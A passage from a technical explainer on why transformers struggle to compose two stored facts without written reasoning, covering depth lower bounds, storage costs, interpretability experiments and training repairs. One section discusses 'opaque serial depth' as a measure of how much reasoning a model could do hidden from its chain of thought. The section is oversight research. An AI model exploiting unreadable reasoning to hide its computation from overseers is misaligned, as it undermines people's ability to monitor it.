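Peng and colleagues also point out that the function g hardly matters to the proof. A single layer has the same trouble with one long list of birthplaces followed by the question of where Einstein was born, if it must answer at the last token. It has to identify Einstein as the subject of the question and search the list in the same step. The theorem therefore describes a limit on one round of attention, and it would apply to many questions that involve only one fact.

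A second layer removes this obstacle, because the model can find Helen in the first layer and look up her profession in the next. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that their argument does not hold for transformers with several layers. They suspected that deeper transformers have the same weakness, but their only support was examples of language models giving wrong answers.

### What changes with several layers

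Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers. They showed that a transformer with L layers can't apply L listed functions in sequence unless its width grows as a power of the prompt length, but that a narrow transformer with one more layer can. Unlike the TC0 exclusions and Sanford and colleagues' lower bound, their result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

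The order of the prompt matters because it lists the functions in reverse, starting with the one the model needs last. The positions holding that function can't attend to later text, so the model can't determine there which of the function's entries will matter. The question comes at the end, where the model has to collect the intermediate results one layer at a time. When every position can also attend to later text, the number of layers needed drops to roughly log L.

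The theorem applies when

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, Hdp is 65,536, or 2¹⁶. The prompt would then need at least 2^(16 × 256) = 2^4096 tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The required length is even greater for deeper models.

No real prompt is anywhere near that long, so the theorem can't explain why an actual language model fails. It is useful because it proves that one extra layer can make an enormous difference for some tasks. But the task that is too hard for two layers is easy with three, and language models have dozens of layers.

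### Facts in the weights

These lower bounds all concern functions that the model reads in the prompt. When a function is listed in the prompt, attention must move the right entry to the position that gives the answer. A stored fact doesn't have to be moved, because the feed-forward network at every position already contains it. In the message game, this means that Xavier knows f before the game begins, so once Grace tells him g(x), he can finish without hearing from Faye.

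The proofs by Sanford and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues let the network at each position compute any function of its state. Under that assumption, a single layer could collect the words "spouse", "performer" and "Imagine" and output "Yoko Ono", because some function maps those words to that name. The assumption makes the lower bounds stronger for facts in the prompt, since they hold even with unlimited computation at each position. But the proofs can't measure how hard it is to store and combine facts in the weights, because they assume the network can do both without limit.

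The complexity results don't cover two-hop lookup either. Peng and colleagues observe that these results apply only when the chain of steps is longer than about the logarithm of the prompt length. A two-hop lookup has two steps however long the prompt is.

The case for two-hop lookup shouldn't assume that feed-forward networks can compute any function, because real ones can't. We can write down weights that let a transformer with ordinary feed-forward networks perform two-hop lookup. Suppose that each word of "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" is one token. The model has to answer at "is", which comes one token after "Imagine", three after "performer" and six after "spouse".

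1. In the first layer, three attention heads look back by one, three and six tokens. They copy the title and the two relations into separate parts of the state at "is".
2. The first feed-forward network has one unit for each fact. The unit for the performer of "Imagine" computes

max(0, a + b − 1)

where a is 1 if the title is "Imagine" and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the first relation is "performer" and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 only if both match, and it then writes a code for John Lennon into an empty part of the state.

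3. The feed-forward network in the second layer works in the same way, but it reads the new code and the second relation. Its unit for the spouse of John Lennon writes a code for Yoko Ono.
4. The output step turns that code into the name.

This lookup works for any pair of facts, whether or not they have appeared together, so limited expressiveness can't explain why models fail on two hops. The lookup requires the second layer to have a unit for John Lennon's spouse. If only the first layer had one, the model would fail in the way Balesni and colleagues describe. The first layer must also write John Lennon in the form that the second layer reads. Whether a model meets these two conditions depends on its training, and the next section looks at where the lookup goes wrong in trained models.

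### The cost of storing facts twice

In the worst case, this construction stores every fact twice. A model without the capacity for both copies might be unable to compose facts even if it has enough layers, so the number of bits required also matters.

In Wang and colleagues' world, picking out one of 2,000 entities takes log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. Each fact has one entity as its answer, so it costs about 11 bits to store, leaving aside the smaller question of which relations each entity has. The alternative to looking up two facts would be to memorise the answer to every possible two-hop question. The table converts the bits to parameters on the assumption that a trained network holds two bits of knowledge in each parameter:

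| What the model stores | Number of answers | Bits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fact once | 40,000 | 440,000 | 220,000 |
| Every fact twice | 80,000 | 880,000 | 440,000 |
| Every two-hop answer | 800,000 | 8.8 million | 4.4 million |

A different storage rate would change all three figures in the last column by the same factor. At one bit per parameter, for instance, storing every fact twice would take 880,000 parameters.

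In a small transformer with states of 768 numbers, a single feed-forward network with an inner layer four times as wide has about 4.7 million parameters. At the assumed rate, that is enough to store all the facts about twenty times over. Lack of room is therefore unlikely to explain failures in experiments of this size, although the one-unit-per-fact construction above needs many more parameters per fact than this estimate assumes.

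A large language model stores far more facts and may have little room to spare, but keeping a second copy of every fact would at most halve the number of different facts it could hold. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because many facts seldom serve as second hops and would not need a second copy.

Each extra hop adds one more copy of the single facts, but it multiplies the number of combinations to memorise by 20. For three-hop questions in the same world, memorising all 16 million answers takes about 176 million bits, while three copies of the single facts take 1.3 million. Memorising also doesn't help with a question whose answer never appeared in training.

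So a transformer has a compact way to store what it needs for two-hop lookup, but these counts don't show that training will find it.

### Measuring how much a model can do silently

Researchers have also tried to quantify the depth of real models, mainly to judge how much reasoning a model could do without showing it in its chain of thought.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are its tokens, so the measure covers a single forward pass. They represent the model as a circuit and count the basic operations along the longest path. They don't count layers because it is often unclear what counts as one layer.

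Operations that can happen side by side don't add to the depth. Adding up n numbers takes about log₂ n steps, since a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies an activation function, which takes two steps.
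- The second multiplies (one step), adds four numbers (two steps) and applies the activation function (one step), which makes four.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes three.

The total is nine. The same method gives a depth of at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the four Google models examined, and at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, the largest. Both figures are for the longest prompt each model accepts.

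Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, give a simple approximation for a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

It assumes that the inner layer of each feed-forward network is four times as wide as the state, that each attention head has a size of about 128, and that attention covers the whole text. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 (2¹³) reading a text of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, for a total depth of about 6,880. This number isn't directly comparable with those for Gemma, because the two papers allow different basic operations.

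Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-source model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000 by their measure, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers of closed models don't publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate their depth. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth would rise much more if models passed hidden states instead of words back to themselves.

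### Why thousands of steps don't mean thousands of hops

A model with a depth of 6,880 can chain far fewer than 6,880 facts. Each step is a basic operation such as one addition or multiplication, and most steps go into the large sums inside each layer. Looking up a fact takes at least one whole feed-forward network, which is dozens of steps. Doubling the width of the 80-layer model to 16,384 would raise its depth to 7,200 by making the sums longer, but the model would still have 80 layers and no room for another lookup.

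These numbers are also upper bounds, because they come from one particular circuit for each model, and another circuit might do the same computation in fewer steps. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable.

Most importantly, the measure depends on the architecture, not on what a model has learned. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training starts, which Sheffield and colleagues count as an advantage. But a model with random weights, which knows no facts, has the same depth as the finished model. Two transformers with the same architecture also have the same depth even if one fails to compose facts and the other succeeds after training on better data, as in Venuto and Venuto's experiment. We can't tell from the depth whether the second fact is in a layer where the model can use it.

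Depth does limit the number of hops. If a model stores each fact separately and needs at least one layer per lookup, then with L layers it can do at most L lookups in a row. The limit is lower if each lookup takes several layers. For example, an 80-layer model that needs five layers per lookup could do at most sixteen hops.

The doubling trick doesn't easily get around this. It works for facts in the prompt because each one has its own positions, and the model can look up the next step for all of them at the same time. In the "Imagine" question, there is no position for John Lennon until the model has found him. To cover two hops with one lookup, the model would have to store "spouse of the performer" as a single relation. It would then be back to memorising combinations, whose number multiplies with every hop. So the limit on hops depends partly on storage, and none of the theorems above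 proves an exact limit for stored facts.

To follow a chain of fifty facts, a 32-layer model would therefore need to have memorised some of the combinations or write out intermediate steps. But a two-hop lookup needs only two layers, and even the eight-layer transformers that failed in the controlled experiments had four times as many.

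## Where inside the network does the second hop fail?

The second hop fails in the upper layers, at least in the small transformers researchers have examined most closely. By about the middle of the network, the model has usually found the bridge entity, even for questions it then answers wrongly. The layers above can't retrieve a fact about that entity unless the fact served as a second hop in training. The best-known explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that the upper layers have no copy of the fact. Later experiments support most of this explanation but suggest that a copy isn't always enough.

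### A circuit in two stages

The transformer that Wang and colleagues trained has eight layers. Its questions contain only three tokens, in the order in which the model needs them, so the "Imagine" question would read

Imagine, performer, spouse → Yoko Ono

After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but no more than 9.2% of new combinations of familiar facts. It came close to 100% on the new combinations only after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement known as grokking. It still failed on facts it had never composed, and a larger model, a larger world or a higher proportion of composed questions did not fix this.

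To work out how the trained model found its answers, Wang and colleagues combined the logit lens with a method called causal tracing:

1. They ran the model on a question and recorded its hidden states.
2. They replaced one token so that the model gave a different answer, and recorded the hidden states again.
3. They ran the original question once more, but inserted one hidden state from the altered run. If the answer changed, the model was relying on that state.

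*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* describes a circuit with two stages that meet at layer 5. Given a query such as "Imagine, performer, spouse", the lower layers retrieve John Lennon and store that result in the hidden state at "performer", while the hidden state at "spouse" keeps the relation. The upper layers use both to retrieve Yoko Ono.

The first stage was in place before grokking began, since the logit lens already showed the bridge entity at layer 5. During grokking, the layer 5 state came to influence the answer much more. So the model probably began by memorising the composed answers whole, and only later learned to look up the second fact. Storing two copies of every fact, as the later method does, takes less room than storing all the composed answers. Training penalised large weights, which favours the method that stores less, and a stronger penalty made grokking happen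 sooner.

This pressure produces second copies only of facts that occur as second hops. Wang and colleagues tested their explanation with a task that combines two facts but doesn't need a late lookup. The model had to compare two people on some attribute, such as age. It can look up both ages at once in the lower layers and compare them in the upper layers. The same kind of transformer learned this task even for facts it had never used in a comparison, so it can combine such facts when neither lookup depends on the other's result.

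They also trained a version whose last four layers shared weights with its first four, so facts learned in the lower half were also available in the upper half. This version did learn to compose facts it had never composed before, although much more slowly than familiar ones.

For a question whose second fact is new to composition, the explanation makes four claims:

- The lower layers still find the bridge entity.
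- The second lookup has to happen in the upper layers, because it needs the result of the first.
- The upper layers have no copy of the second fact.
- Nothing else is missing, so the model would answer correctly if they had one.

### The lower layers find the bridge entity

Wang and colleagues also found the bridge entity at layer 5 in the questions that their model failed. Zhang and colleagues saw the same division between layers in their own eight-layer transformer, trained for 3.5 million steps. The logit lens gave the bridge entity a high probability at the first relation by layer 5, and the final answer became more probable at the second relation in the layers above. This fits the finding that their model failed permanently only when the second fact was new.

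However, being able to read a name from a hidden state doesn't prove that the model can use it. Ye and colleagues read the bridge entity from layer 5 at different stages of training. When the model had only memorised its training data, they could already read the entity in 92% of cases if it came from a fact that the model had composed, and in 68% if it didn't. Later, the model had learned to combine familiar facts but still failed when the first fact was new, even though they could read that fact's bridge entity in 81% of cases.

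Zhang and colleagues therefore tested whether the upper layers could use the state. In the running example, this would mean replacing the state that encodes John Lennon in the "Imagine" question with one from another fact about him, such as "the performer of Jealous Guy". If the upper layers treat both states as the same person, the model should still answer Yoko Ono.

Early in training, this usually failed, so the state for John Lennon still depended on which song had led to him. It began to work for states from facts the model had composed, around the time the model learned new combinations of familiar facts. It worked later for states from facts the model had never composed, when the model also began to succeed on questions where only the first fact was new. When Zhang and colleagues inserted random noise instead, accuracy dropped, which confirmed that the model was using the state.

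Ye and colleagues had found much the same with a slightly different test. They moved the state for a bridge entity into a question with a different second relation, and counted a success only if the model applied that relation to the inserted entity. For example, moving the state for John Lennon into a question about someone's birthplace should make the model answer Liverpool. The transfer worked mainly in the middle layers, at the first relation.

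The first hop is easier because a transformer's attention can't look ahead. The state at "performer" is the same whether the text stops there or continues with "spouse", so learning the single fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" trains the same state that the two-hop question needs. The second hop has no such overlap, because John Lennon is an input token in the single fact about his spouse but only a hidden state in the two-hop question.

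Success with a new first fact still depends on the rest of the training data. It disappeared when Ye and colleagues removed the single facts that the model also saw in composed questions, and also when they raised the share of never-composed facts from 20% to 50% or 70%. The overlap is also less exact in ordinary English, because "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" puts the second relation first.

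### What happens in pretrained models

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the same two stages in six pretrained models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those that a model could answer without the first entity or the first relation. They then compared the questions each model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

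To read a hidden state, they inserted it at the end of a prompt that briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and let the model continue. If it went on to describe John Lennon, they concluded that the state encoded him. They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of "the performer of Imagine", and for the answer at the last token of the whole prompt:

| Model | Bridge entity readable, right → wrong answers | Final answer readable, right → wrong answers |
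|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% → 41% | 73% → 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% → 48% | 71% → 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% → 46% | 74% → 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% → 57% | 86% → 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% → 78% | 80% → 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% → 61% | 77% → 52% |

In most of these models, failed questions differed from correctly answered ones much more in the final answer than in the bridge entity. This suggests that many failures happen after the first hop. Timing may also matter. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 9 of 32 on average, and the final answer at about layer 14. When it answered wrongly, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 12.

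The last column is harder to reconcile with a missing copy. In a third to two thirds of the cases where the model answered wrongly, Biran and colleagues could still read the right answer from one of its internal states. One possible reason is that their method runs that state through more layers, so the model may sometimes finish the lookup only during the reading.

The order of the two stages is also less certain in pretrained models. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which the answer could become readable in an earlier layer than the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick often found no sign of the bridge entity when models answered correctly, and Biran and colleagues accept that pretrained models probably have other ways to reach an answer. The evidence that the second lookup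 happens only after the first is therefore stronger for small transformers, where Yao and colleagues also found that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of hops.

### Moving a state back down

If the lower layers hold facts that the upper layers lack, running a late hidden state through the lower layers again might let the model answer correctly. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method called back-patching. They ran a question the model had answered incorrectly and saved the hidden state at one position after a late layer. They then ran the same question again, inserted the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the model continue. The method doesn't change the weights or give the model any new information.

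| Model | Failures fixed by moving the state at "Imagine" | Failures fixed by moving the state at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

Biran and colleagues counted a failure as fixed if any pair of layers gave the right answer, so these accuracies are not what a usable method would achieve. A 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has more than 3,000. With so many attempts, some of the successes could be luck. Someone using the method on a new question also wouldn't know which pair to choose.

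The pattern of successes fits the storage explanation. In Llama 2 13B, moving the state at the last token worked best when it went from an upper layer to a lower one, where it could reach facts that only the lower layers might hold. But moving a state back also gives the model more computation. A state moved from layer 20 to layer 10 goes through ten extra layers of processing, so the fix would also work for a model that had the fact in its upper layers but found the bridge entity too late to use it.

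Some failures may occur in the first hop. At the position of "Imagine", back-patching worked best with states from the lower layers, where the model is still identifying the performer, so it may have helped the model finish that step. Back-patching is therefore good evidence that in many failed cases the model already has the weights it needs, but it can't show which lookup went wrong.

### What single facts teach the upper layers

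The small transformers give more direct evidence about the upper layers. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the more often a fact appeared as a second hop, the earlier in training the model could use it. On three-hop questions, the model could handle an unfamiliar fact only at the first hop, so it seems to need separate training for each later hop.

Zhang and colleagues propose why single facts don't provide this practice. When the prompt is "John Lennon, spouse", the model's lower layers can retrieve Yoko Ono. The upper layers receive a state that already encodes her and only have to turn it into the output. In the two-hop question, the upper layers receive John Lennon and have to retrieve Yoko Ono themselves.

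They tested this in two ways. First, they looked for a single matrix W that would predict the final hidden state from an earlier one:

final state ≈ W × (state after layer 5)

For single facts, one fixed matrix applied at layer 5 could do nearly everything that the upper layers did, as we would expect if the lookup was already finished. For two-hop questions, its predictions were clearly worse, because the upper layers still had to bring in the bridge entity from another position.

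Second, they blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. In single facts, they stopped the relation from attending to the entity, and in two-hop questions, they stopped the second relation from attending to the first, where the bridge entity is:

| Layers with blocked attention | Single facts | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower layers | accuracy falls sharply | almost no effect |
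| Layers 6 to 8 | minor effect | accuracy falls to nearly zero |

These results show where the trained model does each lookup, but they don't directly prove that the upper layers lack the fact, since a layer might hold a copy that the model doesn't use. One way to test this is to give the upper layers the fact and see whether the model can then answer.

### Training the upper layers alone

Zhang and colleagues retrained the upper layers of their failed transformer. They presented each of the 2,000 facts that it had never composed as two hidden states, one for the entity and one for the relation, fed these into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the right answer. Between rounds of this retraining, they continued the ordinary training so that the model wouldn't lose what it had already learned.

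Accuracy on new second facts improved whether or not the first fact was also new. The unchanged architecture therefore has enough layers to do the second hop and enough room to hold the missing facts.

The extra training took 7,750 steps and less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training. Weights that work were apparently close to the ones ordinary training had reached. This makes it more likely that ordinary training missed them because nothing in the data rewarded the second copies, and less likely that it missed them because they are hard to find.

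The repair doesn't show that a transformer can learn to make such copies by itself. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on single facts and not on two-hop questions, as they point out, but they took the hidden states from composed training questions, so the upper layers received almost exactly the input they would get in the second half of a two-hop question. They also taught every missing fact this way, so the model never had to use a fact that only its lower layers had learned.

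Two further experiments came closer to ordinary inputs. In one, Zhang and colleagues fed the usual token embeddings, which are the vectors that normally enter the first layer, into layer 5 instead, and trained the upper four layers on all the single facts. In the other, they trained the lower and upper halves separately on the single facts, and trained the whole network only on composed questions. The table compares these with standard training and with the version that shares its layers:

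| Training | Only first fact new | Only second fact new | Both facts new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | over 80% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Single facts also fed into layer 5 | 6% | nearly 100% | 4% |
| Each half trained separately on single facts | 25% | high | 15% |
| Upper and lower halves share weights | 97% | 97% | 84% |

When the first fact was familiar, training the upper layers on the second fact was enough for nearly perfect composition, even though the lower and upper halves of the network had separate weights. This strongly supports the storage explanation. But the same training badly damaged performance on new first facts, probably because the bridge entity no longer reached the upper layers in a form they could use. Training the halves separately reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. So the second hop requires the upper layers to have access to the second fact and the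 lower layers to deliver the bridge entity in a usable form. Balesni and colleagues tested a related idea on a pretrained model by fine-tuning one group of layers at a time.

### Sharing the upper and lower layers

The last row of the table shows Zhang and colleagues' second repair. The model runs its four lower layers and then runs them again, so it is a looped transformer like those Kohli and colleagues trained on similar tasks. It has half as many separate layer weights as the standard model, so its advantage can't come from extra storage.

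The figures in that row may be optimistic. Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the looped model gets about 80% right when only the first fact is new and 60% when both are. A looped model based on Llama got 83% right when only the second fact was new and 54% when both were. A model with only four layers, two of them separate, got about 10% right when both facts were new, so reusing layers doesn't work equally well at every size.

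They also tried real facts from Wikidata about people, written in natural language. The original design reached 79% when only the second fact was new and 66% when both were, and the Llama design reached 74% and 62%. But they chose an unusually dense part of the database, because real collections of facts usually have too few two-hop questions per fact for grokking to occur.

Besides helping with storage, looping makes the network represent the bridge entity more consistently. Zhang and colleagues compared a bridge entity's state as it entered the second half of the network with the state that the same entity's name produces near the bottom. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. Because the same layers have to process both states in the looped model,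 training pushes them towards a common form.

### When the fact is there but the form is wrong

A looped transformer can fail to compose two facts that it has learned, which suggests that storage is not the whole problem. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one that answered only 8.3% of questions about entities that had not appeared in a composed question during training. Moving the state for the bridge entity closer to the embedding of its name raised accuracy to nearly 100%.

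Lin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an ordinary transformer. They took the hidden state the model produced for the bridge entity and inserted it where the entity's name would appear in the second fact. The model couldn't retrieve the answer from it. Learning that "Imagine, performer" leads to John Lennon teaches a model to output his name, and learning about his spouse teaches it to read his name as an input. Neither fact requires the model to represent him the same way in both roles.

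Their remedy was to add training examples that repeat the name, such as "John Lennon → John Lennon", which they call an identity bridge. With these examples, standard transformers answered two-hop questions after training only on single facts. Even a one-layer model could do it. That model has no upper layers that could lack a fact, so depth can't explain why it failed without the extra examples.

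The one-layer model works by adding up a score from each token:

score(Yoko Ono) = score from "Imagine" + score from "performer" + score from "spouse"

The relations mainly determine what kind of entity the answer should be, so "Imagine" has to favour Yoko Ono over all the other possible answers. The training data never pairs "Imagine" with Yoko Ono. But the identity example and the fact about his spouse together make the token "John Lennon" favour both John Lennon and Yoko Ono. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to find weights that reuse such patterns, so when the model learns that "Imagine" leads to John Lennon, "Imagine" comes to favour Yoko Ono too.

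Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut, because the model goes directly from the song to the answer without two lookups. It works best when each starting entity has only one possible answer. With one first relation, the modern transformer designs they tested were almost perfect on unseen two-hop questions. The accuracy of these designs fell steadily as the number of first relations rose to nine, and a standard GPT-2 model declined in much the same way as the one-layer model. In fine-tuned language models, Lin and colleagues also found that correct two-hop answers were linked to a direct association between the first entity and the answer.

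*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model. If training includes no identity examples, the vectors for the first entity and the bridge entity stay almost at right angles, and two-hop reasoning fails however well the model has learned the single facts. Adding identity examples makes the vectors line up, and the model then composes perfectly. The proof covers only this simplified model. Wang and colleagues' transformer learned to compose familiar facts without identity examples, because its composed training questions also trained it to use the bridge entity.

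Missing identity examples are also an unlikely explanation for the failures of large pretrained models. As Lin and colleagues note, these models have already learned to copy and restate names from ordinary text. They may still have trouble using a name that exists only as a hidden state in the middle of the network, since copying text mostly trains them on names that appear in the prompt.

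## Can training alone repair an unchanged transformer?

Training alone can repair the failure in small artificial worlds, as Venuto and Venuto showed by changing only the training data. The evidence for full-sized language models is weaker. In the most favourable controlled test, fine-tuned models correctly answered about 20% of questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. Most other training methods teach a model new combinations of facts that it has already practised combining, and they need many more practice questions for each extra hop.

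### Teaching new facts to pretrained models

*The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), later revised and renamed *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether pretrained models can compose facts they have just learned. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and two other models on invented facts.

They made up 693 chains of two facts. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing, so the combined question asks for the birth city of Russ's spouse. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the single facts and the combined question, answered both directly and with written reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, in separate documents, and the combined questions were used as the test. They phrased each fact and each answered question in 30 ways, which gave 68,580 training examples. Because the people are fictional,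 the models couldn't have learned the answers in pretraining.

All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. A model might still have raised the probability of the right city without ranking it first, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which falls as that probability rises. In the two models where they could measure it, the loss was almost the same for the right cities as for cities picked at random from other questions.

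The models did better in two easier settings:

- **Both facts in one document.** Llama 3 8B answered some combined questions correctly if the fact about Russ and the fact about Hay always appeared together in training. Adding a sentence or two about the couple's heights and hobbies made little difference. When the facts about ten other couples were mixed in, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss stayed slightly better than chance.
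- **Both facts in the prompt.** Llama 3 8B also answered some questions without any fine-tuning when the prompt listed the facts for eleven chains in random order.

Neither result shows that the model can look up two stored facts in a row. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document makes "Showing" easy to predict directly from "Russ", so the model doesn't need Hay. When the facts are in the prompt, attention can collect both without retrieving anything from the feed-forward networks.

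The training in the main test also did little to encourage a second lookup. Each bridge entity appeared in two single facts and at most one combined question, which Balesni and colleagues acknowledge may be too few. The models went through the data only once, far less training than Wang and colleagues' transformer needed. But longer training might not have helped on the 243 test chains, because that transformer never learned to combine facts it hadn't practised combining.

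### Why the "curse" was dropped

The original title expressed Balesni and colleagues' conjecture that language models have no general ability to compose separately learned facts. They compared this to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't answer questions that require "B is A". Their tests on real facts also gave the conjecture some support. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family, scored 0% on about half of their question categories, even though they counted only questions for which the model had learned both facts.

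They later added a notice saying that newer research contradicted this reading, and advised against citing the paper until they had revised it. In the revised experiments, only the first fact was invented. To give a made-up example, a model might learn that Russ's favourite singer is John Lennon and then have to name the spouse of Russ's favourite singer. No document in its pretraining data could have linked Russ to Yoko Ono. The models still answered about 20% of such questions correctly on average, with large differences between types of entity.

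Models completely unable to combine the facts would have stayed at chance, so the word "curse" no longer fitted. Balesni and colleagues now warn that the failure to combine two invented facts may result from an experimental setup that differs greatly from how developers train their best models. They also warn that correct answers about real facts may overstate a model's ability, because the model may be relying on facts that appeared together in its training data.

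The 20% result agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that small transformers could use a new fact as the first hop if they had already used the other fact as a second hop. Pretraining may well have given the language models practice using facts about John Lennon as second hops. But Balesni and colleagues didn't test a real fact followed by an invented one, which is the order in which the small transformers fail. Their result therefore shows that language models can sometimes compose new facts, but leaves open whether they can use a newly learned fact as a second hop.

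### Putting the facts in the right layers

Before the revision, Balesni and colleagues had tried to repair the failure by controlling what happened inside Llama 3 8B. Their first attempt was meant to store the second fact in a later layer than the first. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the facts about spouses, then only layers 12 to 24 on the facts about birthplaces, and then the whole network on the combined questions. They went through these stages twice so that the model wouldn't forget the earlier ones. Accuracy on the test chains did not improve.

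This shows that having the facts in the right order isn't enough. It is weaker evidence against the storage explanation, because the model learned the birthplace facts from ordinary text, where its upper layers received a state produced by reading the name "Hay". In the combined question, they would receive a state produced by retrieving Hay as Russ's spouse. Zhang and colleagues' small transformer also failed when neither fact had been combined with another in training, even though its upper layers were trained directly on single facts.

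The second attempt tried to make the model identify the bridge entity. Ordinary training checks only the final answer, so a model can reduce its loss by memorising the answers to the training questions. Balesni and colleagues added a second term:

total loss = ordinary loss + c × bridge loss

The bridge loss was low if the hidden state after layer 10, at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge entity, encoded that entity. One measure of this used the logit lens to check whether the state predicted the entity's name, and the other checked how similar the state was to the vector for that name. The best values of c were 0.01 and 0.1.

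The bridge loss fell to zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the test questions. The model had apparently memorised which entity to encode for each training question instead of learning to retrieve it from the single fact, so the experiment did not test the second lookup. Balesni and colleagues also note that their method rewards a model for encoding the bridge entity but not for using it, and that rewarding its use would be hard to implement in a large model.

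### How the data grow with each hop

Another approach is to give the model more combined questions. Yao and colleagues measured how many a standard transformer needs in order to learn chains of two, three and four facts. In their larger world, 100 starting entities each have 20 relations, and so does every entity further along the chain. This gives 100 × 20^k possible questions with k hops. They counted a task as learned if the model answered more than 80% of unseen questions correctly:

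| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Enough when easier questions came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000 |

Yao and colleagues tried only a few amounts, and these are the smallest that worked, so the true requirements could be somewhat lower. But accuracy can rise abruptly, as it did from 6.3% with a million four-hop training questions to 100% with two million.

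The model does generalise, since two million is only an eighth of the possible four-hop questions. But if the number of training questions needed kept growing tenfold with each hop, five hops would take 20 million. Yao and colleagues didn't test chains that long, but they found the same kind of growth in pretrained models and in models with up to 770 million parameters. Large commercial models also do much worse on longer chains, and *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports scores at or near chance on four-hop questions for every model tested.

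The last column shows the effect of a curriculum, in which training starts with two-hop questions and adds longer ones in stages. This reduced the number of four-hop questions needed by a factor of twenty. The figures leave out the easier questions, so the reduction in total questions is smaller. Mixing all the questions from the start still required two million four-hop questions, so the order matters more than the extra data. Yao and colleagues found that the early stages build the lookup for the first entity in the lower layers, and later stages add lookups above it. Without a curriculum, the network has to learn the whole chain at once.

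Longer chains also need more layers. In the four-hop model, the first bridge entity mattered most in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later ones higher up. Yao and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of layers L needed for k hops in the worst case:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits in each number, d is the width and H is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that where the model attends doesn't depend on which entity the question is about. The bound grows in proportion to k, but with 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, it requires only one layer for every 1.2 million hops. It therefore can't explain why the trained model used one or two more layers for each hop.

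Yao and colleagues held out test questions at random, so nearly every fact in a test question had also appeared in many training questions. These results therefore aren't evidence about facts that the model has never combined with others.

### Adding combinations to real facts

Real data contain far fewer combinations than these artificial worlds. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, measured the shortage with a ratio for each relation r:

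φ(r) = (combined facts that involve r) / (single facts that involve r)

According to Abramov and colleagues, earlier experiments suggest that small transformers begin to compose facts slowly when φ, the ratio of combined to single facts, is about 3.6, and faster as it approaches 18. The public set of Wikipedia-based multi-hop questions they worked with has a ratio of only about 0.5. Raising it to 3.6 without adding single facts would take about seven times as many combined facts.

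The ratio φ should matter because a model with N single facts can either memorise φN combined answers or store second copies of the N facts. Memorising the answers takes roughly half as much room as storing the copies when φ is 0.5, and roughly eighteen times as much when φ is 18. At the higher ratio, training that penalises large weights should favour the second copies, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

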